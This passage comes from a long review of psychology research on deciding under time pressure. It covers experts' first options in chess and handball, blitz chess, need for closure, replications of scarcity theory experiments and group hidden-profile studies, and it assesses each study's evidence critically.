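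The model implies that an experienced person's first idea should be much better than a random one. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, tested this by having chess players say aloud each move they considered. According to a summary of the results in *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation* (Belling, Suss and Ward, 2015), 41 of the players' 64 first moves were acceptable. About 10 would have been acceptable if the players had chosen at random, because grandmasters judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable. The first moves were also better, on average, than the moves the players thought of later.

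Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, found something similar in handball. They showed 85 players of medium skill video clips that froze just before the player with the ball acted. Each participant imagined being that player and gave the first action that came to mind, then any others, and finally the one they would choose. Participants usually thought of two or three actions, and the first was typically better than the rest. Those who thought of more tended to make worse final choices. Johnson and Raab called the underlying rule "take the first". In 2007 they repeated the procedure with 69 players of varying skill, and the better players thought of fewer actions and chose better ones.

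These results don't show that thinking of more options makes a choice worse. Poor understanding of the situation may lead a player both to list more actions and to choose badly. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, contrast the handball researchers' view that "less is more" with the view that "quantity breeds quality", which is common in research on generating ideas. The two views are partly about different things. Suppose someone's first idea is worth 7 out of 10 and her next two are worth 5 and 8. The extra ideas lower the average but raise the value of the best one. She gains only if she can tell that the third idea is the best.

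More recent chess studies suggest that the advantage of the first idea depends on skill. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 players, including grandmasters. They thought of about three moves per position, and the moves got worse from the first to the third. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) tested 92 players, who were weaker on average, on the same four positions. They had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four more minutes to work through the consequences and make a final choice.

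These players thought of 2.2 moves on average and kept their first one in only 37% of cases. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the stronger players listed more moves. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option works reliably only at higher levels of skill. The skill needed may differ between tasks, since the handball players had medium skill and their first ideas were still their best.

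Experts in Raab and colleagues' study rated the players' moves at 2.3 on average when players had 15 seconds and 2.9 when they had time to think, on a scale where the best move scored 5. This difference casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that the players' quick choices were no worse than their considered ones.

Other studies have found that even very good players can improve on their first idea by thinking longer. Belling and colleagues describe an experiment by Moxley and others in which both chess experts and weaker tournament players chose better moves after deliberating than the moves they first thought of. In *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices* (2022), handball players responded with actual movements, and the elite players took longer than the amateurs and made better choices.

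### How much skill survives in fast chess

Fast chess offers another test, because players have little time to look ahead and must rely more on recognition. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. That is less than 5% of the normal time, or seven to eight seconds a move in a forty-move game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Burns took this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference between strong and weak players.

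Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, drew a different conclusion from games on an online chess server and world championship matches. They found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got shorter. If strong players relied mainly on recognition, a short limit should have hurt them less than their weaker opponents. Van Harreveld and colleagues therefore argue that looking ahead matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

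The findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A high correlation means that the best players at normal speed are usually still the best at blitz, but everyone could be playing much worse. Burns also found that fast play narrowed the gap between players, which has more than one possible explanation. If haste makes everyone blunder at random more often, the weaker player will win more games, whether or not the stronger one depends on looking ahead.

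There is a similar disagreement about how much the world's best player lost when he had less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined Garry Kasparov's games against about six grandmasters at once and described his performance as only slightly below his usual rating. Van Harreveld and colleagues reply that it was about 100 rating points lower, enough to drop him from first in the world to around tenth at the time. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to win about 64% of the points available in their games. So Kasparov with little time was still an exceptional player, but he would have lost a match to Kasparov with plenty of time. Recognition may be enough to find a good move, but finding the best one seems to take longer.

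### Counting ideas under a deadline

Blitz results measure how well people play in a hurry, but not how many moves they consider. Belling and colleagues counted the options that 21 recreational soccer players thought of with and without a deadline. The players had played under a coach for ten years on average.

The players watched clips from a real match. Each clip stopped just before the player with the ball acted, leaving only the ball and the pitch lines on the screen. In half of the clips, participants imagined having the ball and drew the actions they were considering. In the other half, they were defenders and drew what they thought the opponent might do. Sometimes they had 10 seconds to draw and sometimes as long as they liked. Two experienced players had decided beforehand which actions were relevant in each clip.

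When participants imagined having the ball, they drew fewer possible actions with the deadline, and the ones they left out were mostly irrelevant. They still drew about 1.7 per clip, of which 0.8 were relevant. Their choices were no worse with the deadline, as they picked the best action in 1.3 of six clips with it and 0.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As defenders, they drew 1.7 possible actions with the deadline and 1.9 without it, but the researchers found no clear evidence that they left out irrelevant ones in particular.

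These results fit the idea that better options come to mind earlier, so that a deadline mainly excludes the worse ones. But they do not support the advice to think of as few options as possible, because under the deadline, participants who drew more relevant actions chose the best one more often, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since a player has to think of the best action before choosing it, which presumably adds one to the count of relevant actions.

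The deadline may also have limited how many options people had time to draw, rather than how many they thought of. With only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the quality of their choices. As defenders, the players drew fewer than two actions per clip even without a deadline, so there was little room for the deadline to reduce that number.

Counts from other studies are hard to compare with these because researchers disagree about what an option is. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) describes a study in which police officers faced a simulated confrontation and even "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option. By that definition, a hurried officer who thinks hard about the danger could have a high option count without thinking of more than one thing to do.

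### Wanting an answer

Mann and Tan's hurried students made shorter lists even though they had enough time, so running out of time cannot explain every short list. One reason the researchers suggested was that the students wanted to have the matter settled. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this wish the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer, whatever it is, instead of continued uncertainty.

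According to Kruglanski, people with a high need for closure "seize" on an answer that early information suggests and then "freeze" on it, so they stop looking for others. Time pressure raises this need because it increases the drawbacks of thinking further. Noise and tiredness can raise it too, while fear of being wrong lowers it.

Kruglanski and Freund tested the effect of time pressure in three experiments published in 1983. In one, participants judged a job candidate after hearing good information followed by bad, or the reverse. Those under time pressure gave more weight to whatever they had heard first. In another, trainee teachers graded an essay, and the writer's supposed ethnic background influenced hurried teachers more. In the third, participants estimated probabilities, and those who were hurried stayed closer to the figure they had started from.

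Lack of time alone could produce all three results, since someone who cannot take in the later information has to rely on the earlier. But Kruglanski and Freund also weakened the effects by leading some participants to expect that others would evaluate their judgments. This expectation gave them no extra time, so their motivation must have mattered as well.

The 1983 experiments measured how people judged. In 1987, Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski measured how many answers people thought of. They showed people close-up photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, and asked them to list what each object might be. People encouraged to want a clear-cut answer listed fewer possibilities than people encouraged to be accurate. This is only indirect evidence that a deadline makes people think of fewer actions by raising their need for closure, because the experiment varied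 motivation rather than time and the participants were identifying objects, not deciding what to do.

A fire commander may consider only one option because he has recognised the situation and expects the action to work, while a person who badly wants closure may do so because any answer ends the uncertainty. The difference should show when the first idea fails. The officer at the highway sign gave up the harness within seconds of seeing that it wouldn't fit. Suppose the renter shuts off her own water and the ceiling keeps dripping. With a plumber's experience, she would go straight upstairs, but if she were fixed on the idea that the leak was hers, she might keep tightening the valve.

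## Scarcity theory: close attention to one problem and neglect of others

A renter with one hour to find a flat may compare the flats carefully and still leave a letter from her bank unopened. Mullainathan and Shafir argue in *Scarcity* (2013) that this sort of neglect occurs because the shortage itself takes up people's attention, and that people who are short of time, money, food or company therefore come to think in similar ways.

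### The claims and how they connect

According to scarcity theory, a renter with little time to choose a flat keeps thinking about that choice. This narrow focus, called tunneling, helps her use her limited time well, a benefit known as the focus dividend. It also makes her neglect other matters, such as a letter from her bank.

Because she is thinking only about the pressing problem, she also borrows time from the future. She might put off work until tomorrow to view one more flat, without considering how full tomorrow already is. Her constant concern about time also uses up bandwidth, the mental capacity available for reasoning and self-control.

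Mullainathan and Shafir illustrate the theory with Mullainathan's own life. He had more to do than he had time for, and one late reply to an email had sent a project in the wrong direction. Correcting it took extra work, so putting off the reply used more time than it saved. He resolved to refuse all new requests, but a week later he agreed to write a book chapter. He and Shafir wrote it in a rush and behind schedule.

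They compare him with Shawn, an office manager in Cleveland who was behind on his bills and kept finding new reasons to spend. They liken a missed deadline to an overdue bill, and a double-booked meeting to a bounced cheque. The comparison makes the theory easy to grasp, but it doesn't show that the same mental process was at work in both men.

Some of the claims could also be true even if others are false. Someone might concentrate on an urgent task without reasoning any worse afterwards, or borrow time for reasons unrelated to her attention.

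### One problem or one option?

Tunneling narrows the set of problems a person attends to, but not necessarily the options she considers for the problem she is focused on. The renter may look at more flats because she has forgotten about the bank. Conversely, a fire commander who considers only one action may still be keeping track of his crew and the house next door.

The main experiments on the theory examine how people handle problems rather than how they weigh options. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated five experiments they first published in 2012. Their 13 analyses cover how carefully people used a limited budget, how much they borrowed, how well they scored and how they did on a later test, but not how many options they considered.

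Scarcity may even make people consider more options. *Poverty and economic decision making* (De Bruijn and Antonides, 2021), a critical review of scarcity theory, includes among the theory's main propositions "trade-off thinking", the idea that people short of money weigh each expense against other things they could buy. Most of the studies reviewed support this idea, although methodological problems prevented a firm conclusion. It may not extend to time, since people often overlook the opportunity cost of their time unless somebody mentions it.

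### Scarce shots and scarce guesses

In all five experiments, people played computer games with either a small or a large budget. They received it in equal instalments, one per round, and could save what they didn't use. In some versions they could also borrow from later rounds to continue the current one. The 2012 experiments had 60 to 143 players each. The 2019 versions, which Shah and colleagues ran online, had 876 to 1,439.

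In one game, players used a slingshot to fire blueberries at waffles. They had either three or 15 shots per level, and some could borrow extra shots by giving up two later shots for each one. The table compares the original results with those of the repeat. The aiming times are typical values, converted from averages of logarithms.

| | 2012, few shots | 2012, many shots | 2019, few shots | 2019, many shots |
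|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent aiming the first shot of a level | 3.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 1.91 |
| Share of budget borrowed | 24% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Both times, players with few shots aimed for longer and earned more per shot. This fits the idea of a focus dividend, but part of the difference in points may arise simply because players hit the easiest targets first. The fifteenth shot at a level would then usually earn less than the third, however carefully they aimed.

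It is also unclear whether scarcity made one group more attentive or plenty made the other less so. In the 2012 study, players with few shots aimed for longer on their first shot than players with many, before anyone could have become bored. In the 2019 study, that difference was only about 0.2 seconds, which could be due to chance. The players with many shots may therefore have started out nearly as careful as the others and lost interest as the game went on.

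Another game tested whether close attention tires people out. Players guessed letters in word puzzles, with either 84 or 280 guesses in total, and then took an attention test in which they sometimes had to press the key on the opposite side from a shape on the screen. In 2012, players with 84 guesses got 45 of 80 answers right on the attention test, while those with 280 got 53. A separate team failed to reproduce this result in 2018, which prompted Shah and colleagues to repeat all five experiments.

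When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment themselves, the players with few guesses did slightly better, with 44 correct answers compared with 42. They suggest that the other group may have been more tired because it made many more guesses and finished many more puzzles. Whatever the reason, the experiment no longer supports the claim that scarcity causes mental fatigue.

### Borrowing time

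Three of the experiments made time scarce. Players answered trivia questions that each had several good answers, and earned points for each answer they guessed. Some had 300 seconds for the whole game, or 15 per question, and others had 1,000 seconds, or 50 per question. The game ended when the time ran out, so spending longer on one question left less time for the rest.

In the first of these experiments, some players had to move on when their time for a question was up. Others could continue, but each extra second took either one second or, at 100% interest, two seconds off their total budget.

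Suppose a player has 300 seconds for 20 questions, or 15 seconds each, but spends 25 on every question. If she borrows the ten extra seconds without interest, she gets through 12 questions. If interest means that each borrowed second takes two from her budget, every question uses 35 seconds and she gets through only eight or nine.

If she finds three answers in the first 15 seconds of a question and one more in the next ten, she will do best by moving on after 15 seconds, because answers come faster at the start of a new question. She would find 60 answers without borrowing time, 48 with interest-free borrowing and about 34 with interest.

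The players' results followed the same pattern. In the table, a score of 0 is the average for players with the same time budget, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The scores show how borrowing affected each group, but not which group earned more points.

| | 2012, 300 s | 2012, 1,000 s | 2019, 300 s | 2019, 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time budget borrowed | 22% | 8% | 29% | 8% |
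| Score without borrowing | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Score with interest-free borrowing | 0.08 | −0.31 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Score when borrowing cost interest | −0.48 | 0.25 | −0.41 | −0.11 |

Players with little time borrowed a larger share of it and scored best when they couldn't borrow. In 2019, being able to borrow at interest lowered their average score by 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for players with plenty of time.

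These players reached fewer questions because they spent too long looking for more answers to the one on the screen. They would have done better to settle for the first few answers that came to mind. Tunneling on a problem can therefore make people search for answers more thoroughly than they should, instead of settling early for a good-enough option.

In that experiment, players might not have noticed how much time they lost by borrowing until the game ended. Shah and colleagues therefore ran another version in which players saw the effect of their debt immediately. After each question, the computer divided the remaining time equally among the remaining questions. At 100% interest, a player who spent 25 seconds on the first question would have about 13.9 seconds for the second. If she spent 25 seconds again, she would have about 12.7 for the third.

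Players with 300 seconds still borrowed 27% of their budget in 2012 and 26% in 2019, while those with 1,000 seconds borrowed 3% and 7%. The time allowance of the 300-second players shrank by an average of about two seconds per question in 2012 and about 1.4 seconds in 2019.

They also borrowed a growing share of what they had left, though not necessarily because they became more reckless. Someone who keeps spending 25 seconds on every question will borrow a growing share as her allowance shrinks.

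### Previews of the next question

The last experiment tested for neglect more directly. Some players could see the next question at the bottom of the screen while they worked on the current one, which could help them decide when to move on. If the next question looked easy, for example, they could save their time for it. Players who borrowed time lost three later seconds for each second they borrowed.

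In a 2012 study by Shah and colleagues, the previews raised the average score of players with plenty of time from −0.35 to 0.32. Players with little time scored almost the same with previews as without them. The researchers took this as a sign that these players were too absorbed in the current question to use the information.

Players with little time might also have been right to ignore the preview. If reading it takes two seconds, it uses 13% of a 15-second allowance but only 4% of a 50-second one. Shah and colleagues reply that these players were borrowing too much time anyway, so they could have spent some of those seconds on the preview and moved on sooner. That would have helped them if the preview had persuaded them to stop, but they couldn't have known this before reading it.

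The result was much weaker in 2019. The previews raised the scores of players with plenty of time only from −0.07 to 0.08, and again did not raise the others' scores. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. Because the previews helped almost nobody, the experiment can't show that one group neglected them.

### Why people borrow too much

Shah and colleagues count nine of the 13 original analyses as replicated, two as pointing the same way but much weaker, and two as failed. Seven of the nine successes concern borrowing, and the other two show that players with few shots aimed for longer and earned more per shot. So there is strong evidence that people with small budgets borrow too much, but not that tunneling is the reason.

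A different explanation is that everyone works on a question until they are satisfied with their answers. If that takes 25 seconds, a player with 50 seconds per question never has to borrow time, while a player with 15 always does. Both players have the same aspiration level and are equally absorbed in the question.

Shah and colleagues considered this explanation in 2012 and rejected it because players with small budgets seemed more engaged. Part of their evidence was a finding about mental fatigue that later failed to replicate. The finding that these players aimed for longer did replicate, but it comes from a game in which shots were scarce and players could take unlimited time over each one. When time itself is scarce, players who think for longer have less of it left.

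If close attention to the current round makes people neglect later ones, players who aim for longer should also borrow more. The 2012 data seemed to show this, with a correlation of 0.34 between aiming time and subsequent borrowing in rounds where players with few shots borrowed. In 2019, the correlation was −0.007, so players who aimed for longer did not borrow more.

On either explanation, the players made the mistake of not lowering their standard enough. Like a renter whose viewings become more costly, they should have settled for less and moved on sooner. They may not have been thinking about later questions, or may have thought about them but misjudged what they were giving up by taking extra time.

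A reminder about later questions should help a player who has forgotten them, but a player who has misjudged how many answers she loses by borrowing time needs to see that number. Preventing borrowing helps both players, at least in a game where the experimenter has already divided the time sensibly. In ordinary life, though, a rigid timetable could stop the renter from spending longer on a decision that deserves it.

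### Replications of other scarcity studies

The 2012 paper inspired many further studies. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 of them, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original. They drew the 20 from papers that cited the 2012 experiments, included scarcity in their design and contained a study that could be repeated online.

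Only four of the 20 replications gave a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than the original in 80% of the replications and went in the opposite direction in 30%. In three of the four significant replications, participants thought about a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer decision.

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues later revised their count in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review and an assessment* (2022). They withdrew one unsuccessful replication because its materials differed from those of the original study. They also acknowledged that two of the 20 original results had not been significant. One of these was itself a failed 2018 attempt to reproduce the fatigue result, so a second failure to reproduce it agreed with the original.

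That leaves 17 studies that had originally reported a significant effect, of which four replicated. Shah and three co-authors also pointed out errors in the analysis of two other replications, but correcting them hardly changed the results.

A success rate of about one in four is poor, but the audit gives more reason to doubt claims that merely thinking about scarcity affects people's reasoning, well-being or attitudes to products than to doubt the results of the time-budget games. Many of the studies in the sample asked people to remember or imagine being short of something, or showed them pictures suggesting scarcity. The games gave people an actual shortage, and their main results held up in samples of around a thousand.

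### Does scarcity reduce bandwidth?

The best-known evidence on bandwidth concerns money. Mullainathan and Shafir describe a study in a New Jersey shopping mall, where people imagined that their car needed a repair costing either $300 or $3,000, with insurance paying half. They then solved visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Richer and poorer people did about equally well after thinking about the cheap repair. After the expensive one, the poorer group did worse by the equivalent of 13 or 14 IQ points.

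Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zhao also tested Indian sugarcane farmers before and after the harvest, and the same farmers scored lower before it, when money was short. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, note that similar studies found the effect in Zambia and Uganda but not in Brazil. They add that preparing for a harvest can cause stress and lost sleep. The farmers may have been short of time as well as money, and the study cannot separate their effects.

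Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, reach rather different estimates. In *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, de Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024) combined 256 results and found that people short of money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on average. The gap fell to 0.15 once the researchers accounted for education. Their data include many comparisons between richer and poorer people, who also differ in other ways.

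Szecsi and colleagues included only studies in which people's supply of real money changed before the test, either through an experiment or an event such as payday. This left 26 results from 14 studies, with about 30,000 participants. The estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly one IQ point, and the true effect was unlikely to be more than three points.

They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are with and without an effect. It was 1.35, meaning the data were only slightly more likely if there was an effect, so the existing evidence doesn't settle whether there is one. Studies that gave people cash with no conditions provided moderate evidence for an effect, while those that tested people around payday provided moderate evidence against one.

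These averages don't directly contradict the mall study, because Szecsi and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical money. Worrying about a particular bill could impair someone's reasoning for a few minutes even if having a little more money generally makes little difference. But the mall result is weak evidence that everyone short of money has much less bandwidth, and even weaker evidence that people short of time do.

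### From money to time

The trivia games show that people with little time can borrow too much of it, just as people with few shots do. The players knew exactly how much time they would lose later for each extra second they borrowed, and they could save any seconds they didn't use. Outside the laboratory, a renter who puts off her work doesn't know how much time she will lose later, and she can't save a free hour from this week for the next. She may find it even harder than the players did to judge the consequences of a delay.

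It is less clear whether a shortage of time draws attention in the same way as a shortage of money, because most of the direct evidence on attention involves money. In *Scarcity captures attention and induces neglect*, Tomm and Zhao (2016) tracked people's eyes as they ordered a meal from a restaurant menu with a small or a large budget ($20 or $100, according to De Bruijn and Antonides). People with the small budget looked at prices for longer and remembered them better, but were less likely to notice a discount that would have been especially useful to them.

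Someone with $20 has to check whether she can afford each dish, so it is sensible for her to look at prices. Price is also just one attribute of a meal, so the focus on it resembles the filtration seen in studies of time pressure. Overlooking the discount is better evidence for tunneling, because people missed something outside their focus that would have eased the shortage.

Tomm and Zhao tested the same idea with time in a later study. According to Coglode's *Time Scarcity*, 90 people had either 10 or 40 minutes to solve 50 puzzles. On half the puzzles, a notice said that the question was worth no points and could be skipped. The notices were most valuable to the people with the least time, since someone with 10 minutes has an average of 12 seconds per puzzle, but 24 seconds for each remaining puzzle if she skips all the worthless ones.

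In *Attentional trade-offs under resource scarcity*, Tomm concludes from seven experiments that scarcity makes people miss helpful information of this kind and forget to carry out useful actions later. The puzzle design is closer to the renter's situation than any study of prices. But people who spend only 12 seconds on a puzzle have less time to notice a message beside it. To show that their attention is narrower, researchers would have to compare people who had the message in view for the same length of time.

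Stress may also link time scarcity to people's choices. *The Impact of Time Scarcity on Risky Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people made riskier choices when short of time. They also felt more stressed, which statistically accounted for at least part of the effect. More resilient people felt less stress and took fewer risks.

This result is weak evidence about tunneling, since a person can be stressed without neglecting anything. It also belongs to a literature with mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people take more risks, according to Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, which introduces a meta-analysis covering more than 40 years of research.

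Shortages of time and money may also mean different things to people. Dou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in scarcity*, point out that being busy can suggest that a person is important and in demand, while being short of money can feel like a personal failure. They expected both shortages to make people more afraid of failing, but only a shortage of money to weaken their drive to succeed.

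A survey of 200 people in China fitted this prediction. After allowing for income, education and perceived social status, those who felt short of money reported less drive to succeed, while feeling short of time made no difference. However, people with less drive may also end up with less money, so the survey doesn't show which came first.

Dou and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people recalled times when they had been short of money or time. In the first, both kinds of memory increased fear of failure and lowered the drive to succeed. In the second, people recalled being short of one resource while having enough of the other. Their drive to succeed was lower than a control group's, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale after recalling a shortage of money and by 0.41 points after recalling a shortage of time.

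Only the 0.47-point drop was statistically significant, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a shortage of time alone does not reduce ambition. But the two drops were almost the same size and came from groups of only 40 people each, so they are weak evidence that the two shortages differ. The experiments are at least as consistent with Mullainathan and Shafir's view that both shortages have similar effects. They also rely on self-reports and on asking people to recall scarcity, which is one of the methods that did badly in O'Donnell and colleagues' replications.

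Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks lasting minutes, not from people who feel short of time every week. De Bruijn and Antonides found consistent laboratory evidence of focus and overborrowing, but a lack of field studies on whether these effects occur in everyday life. De Almeida and colleagues mention one field study that found signs of tunneling among farmers during droughts, but it concerns financial hardship rather than time scarcity.

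Field research on time would also need a good measure of scarcity. De Bruijn and Antonides criticise studies of poverty for measuring scarcity by income, because people on the same income can differ in whether they feel they have enough. Counting free hours would raise the same problem, because someone with a full diary may still feel she has enough time.

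## How groups share information and decide under a deadline

Suppose the renter and two friends want to share a flat and have to choose between two before the agent's office closes. One friend has met the neighbours, the other has checked the buses, and the renter has noticed damp in a bathroom. Together they know enough to choose well, but only if each says what she knows, and some of it may never come up when time is short.

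### How facts go unspoken

Suppose eleven equally important facts bear on the choice, seven in favour of flat A and four in favour of flat B. All three friends know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two more facts for A that the others don't. So each friend knows three facts for A and four for B, and arrives preferring B, although all eleven facts together favour A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can tell from her own facts which option is best.

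This distribution comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which argues that discussion often fails to correct such a bias. One reason is that any of the three friends can bring up a fact they all know, but only one can bring up a fact that she alone knows. If each friend mentions any given fact she knows with probability p, an unshared fact comes up with probability p and a shared one with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

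A friend will prefer A only if she hears at least two of the four facts for A that she doesn't already know, since one would only produce a tie. The table shows how likely this is for different values of p, which should be higher when the friends have longer to talk.

| Chance that a friend mentions a fact she knows | Facts for A that come up, on average | Facts for B that come up, on average | Chance that a given friend hears enough to prefer A |
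|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 40% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 80% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 97% |

In the shortest discussion, the friends hear slightly more in favour of B than of A, and each will probably still prefer B. Real groups may do worse, because Stasser and Titus expect people to remember and mention facts that support the option they already like. If the friends mention 60% of the facts they know in favour of B but only 20% of those in favour of A, the group hears an average of 3.7 facts for B and 1.7 for A.

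To test their argument, Stasser and Titus had students read about three imaginary candidates for student president, hand back the descriptions, and choose a candidate in groups of four. When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member had read only some of the facts, including just a quarter of the best candidate's good points. Each of these groups still had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned members that others might know things they didn't, but only 18% of the groups chose the best candidate. All seven of those groups included at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

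Sharing the facts may not be enough for a group to find the best option. *Process gains in group decision making* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every harmful effect of working in a group, yet participants still failed to solve some hidden profiles. In the flat example, each friend gives a new fact its full weight, but a real person who already prefers B might dismiss two good points about A.

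### The Attentional Focus Model

Stasser and Titus did not vary how long groups had to talk. In 1992, the psychologists Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed the Attentional Focus Model to explain why time pressure sometimes helps groups and sometimes harms them.

In the model, many things can occupy a group's attention, including the facts of the problem, the quality of the result, the clock and the other people in the room. Time pressure draws attention to whatever seems most central to finishing the task and away from everything else, and the group bases its discussion and decision on what stands out. This helps the group avoid wasting time if it needs nothing else, but does harm if it also needs facts that seem marginal or that only one member knows.

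For example, if the two flats differ only in rent, the three friends lose nothing by discussing only rent. But if one flat has serious damp that only the renter has seen, discussing only rent could lead them to choose that flat.

The model also predicts that group members with very little time will concentrate on finishing. With a suitable amount, they will consider a wide range of relevant facts and care about doing the job well. With far too much, the task will seem less pressing and they will drift into socialising. Performance should therefore be best under moderate time pressure, so a graph of performance against time pressure should look like an upside-down U.

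Karau and Kelly tested this in 1992 by giving groups scarce, adequate or ample time. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups* (Baumann, 1998) reports that performance followed the predicted curve, with the best results at adequate time, and that groups socialised less as time grew shorter. Baumann points out that having less time also makes a task harder, so the poor results with scarce time may have nothing to do with attention. This doesn't explain why groups with ample time did worse than those with adequate time, since extra time should not make a task harder.

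Baumann tested whether hurried people only have less time to socialise or also become less aware of one another. He had students solve anagrams individually while sitting in groups of three. Everyone had the same time, but groups received 75%, 100% or 150% of the number of anagrams an average person could solve. Afterwards, the students estimated how well the other two had done and described what they looked like.

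Students under more time pressure remembered less about the others' appearance, with average scores falling from 19.1 to 16.6 to 12.9. Their estimates of the others' performance stayed about as accurate, probably because Baumann had asked for similar estimates after a practice round, which made performance seem relevant. This fits the idea that time pressure makes people ignore what seems unimportant. Ignoring such information could still harm a group whose members don't realise they need to keep track of one another.

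The students also solved the largest share of their anagrams under moderate pressure and the smallest under severe pressure. But a student given 150% of the anagrams she can solve is bound to leave some unfinished. Baumann tried to correct for this using each student's score in a practice round with the same proportions. Whether or not the correction worked, the students worked alone, so poor coordination cannot explain his curve. He acknowledges that Karau and Kelly's curve may also come from how individuals respond to time pressure.

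*Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (2014), a study of 111 project teams, suggests that the link between the time pressure teams feel and their performance is non-linear outside the laboratory too. The link also depended on how actively someone in the team managed its schedule.

### Choosing between two drugs

Baumann's students had no information to share, so their results could not show how time pressure affects a hidden profile. Three experiments tested this with the same kind of task, in which groups of three students played managers at a drug company deciding which of two cholesterol drugs to sell. Together, the facts favoured one drug, but the researchers distributed them so that members usually started out preferring the other.

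Karau's doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, describes an experiment in which some groups started with a mild preference for the wrong drug and others with a strong one. Members could look at their fact sheets during the discussion. Time pressure worsened decisions only in groups that started with a strong preference. This makes sense if hurried groups mostly act on what members already believe.

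Kelly and Karau found nearly the opposite in an experiment published in 1999, in which members had to rely on memory. Time pressure made decisions worse when groups mildly preferred the wrong drug. When groups strongly preferred the wrong drug, hurried groups chose the right one slightly more often than unhurried groups, but this difference could have been due to chance. Time pressure helped when members had all the facts and already leaned towards the right drug.

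*Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) suggests several reasons to doubt the surprising result for strong preferences. The hurried groups felt little time pressure, even though Kelly and Karau had asked them to imagine a stressful job in which a quick decision was essential. These groups also had to imagine reporting their choice to the company's president, which may have made them more careful, and their instructions put more emphasis on being correct.

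Bowman therefore ran a new experiment with 118 groups and a stronger incentive to hurry. He told every group that choosing the right drug could enter them in a lottery for $20 per member. Only the fastest correct answers from the hurried groups would qualify, and these groups had a stopwatch on the table.

Each member's sheets strongly favoured the wrong drug, A. They listed seven benefits and four problems for A, and four benefits and seven problems for B. The full set of facts favoured B, which had twelve benefits and nine problems, while A had nine benefits and twelve problems. Among 49 students who read everything, 82% preferred B, compared with only 13% of group members before their discussion.

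Bowman also varied what members could consult as they talked. Some had to rely on memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had sheets with the facts only they knew underlined. The table shows how many groups in each condition chose the right drug.

| During the discussion, members had | Hurried groups | Unhurried groups |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memories | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Their fact sheets | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
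| Fact sheets with unshared facts underlined | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All conditions combined | 16 of 60 (27%) | 26 of 58 (45%) |

The hurried groups did worse overall. They talked for 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.9 for the others, and said they had focused more on facts that everyone knew. Groups that talked for longer were more likely to be right, with a correlation of 0.37. The longer discussions may not have caused the better decisions, because members who disagree will talk for longer and may also be more likely to discover that their first choice was wrong.

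Extra time made no difference to groups that relied on memory, perhaps because members had forgotten facts they needed and longer discussion would not bring them back. However, the effect of time pressure did not differ reliably between the three conditions in Bowman's analysis. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups*, the later published version of the experiment, reports that groups with fact sheets benefited most from extra time. Those groups favoured unshared facts in their discussions, while groups relying on memory favoured shared ones.

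Bowman's hurried groups had no deadline, but each minute they talked lowered their chance of being among the fastest, so they faced an opportunity cost of time. They may have chosen to risk a worse decision for a better chance of the prize. The experiment shows that hurried groups share less of what they know, but not what these groups would have done with a fixed limit of, say, four minutes.

The three experiments differ most on groups that start with a mild preference for the wrong option.

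| Experiment | Effect of time pressure with a mild wrong preference | Effect with a strong wrong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Karau | No harm found | Worse decisions |
| Kelly and Karau, 1999 | Worse decisions | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
| Bowman | Not tested | Worse decisions |

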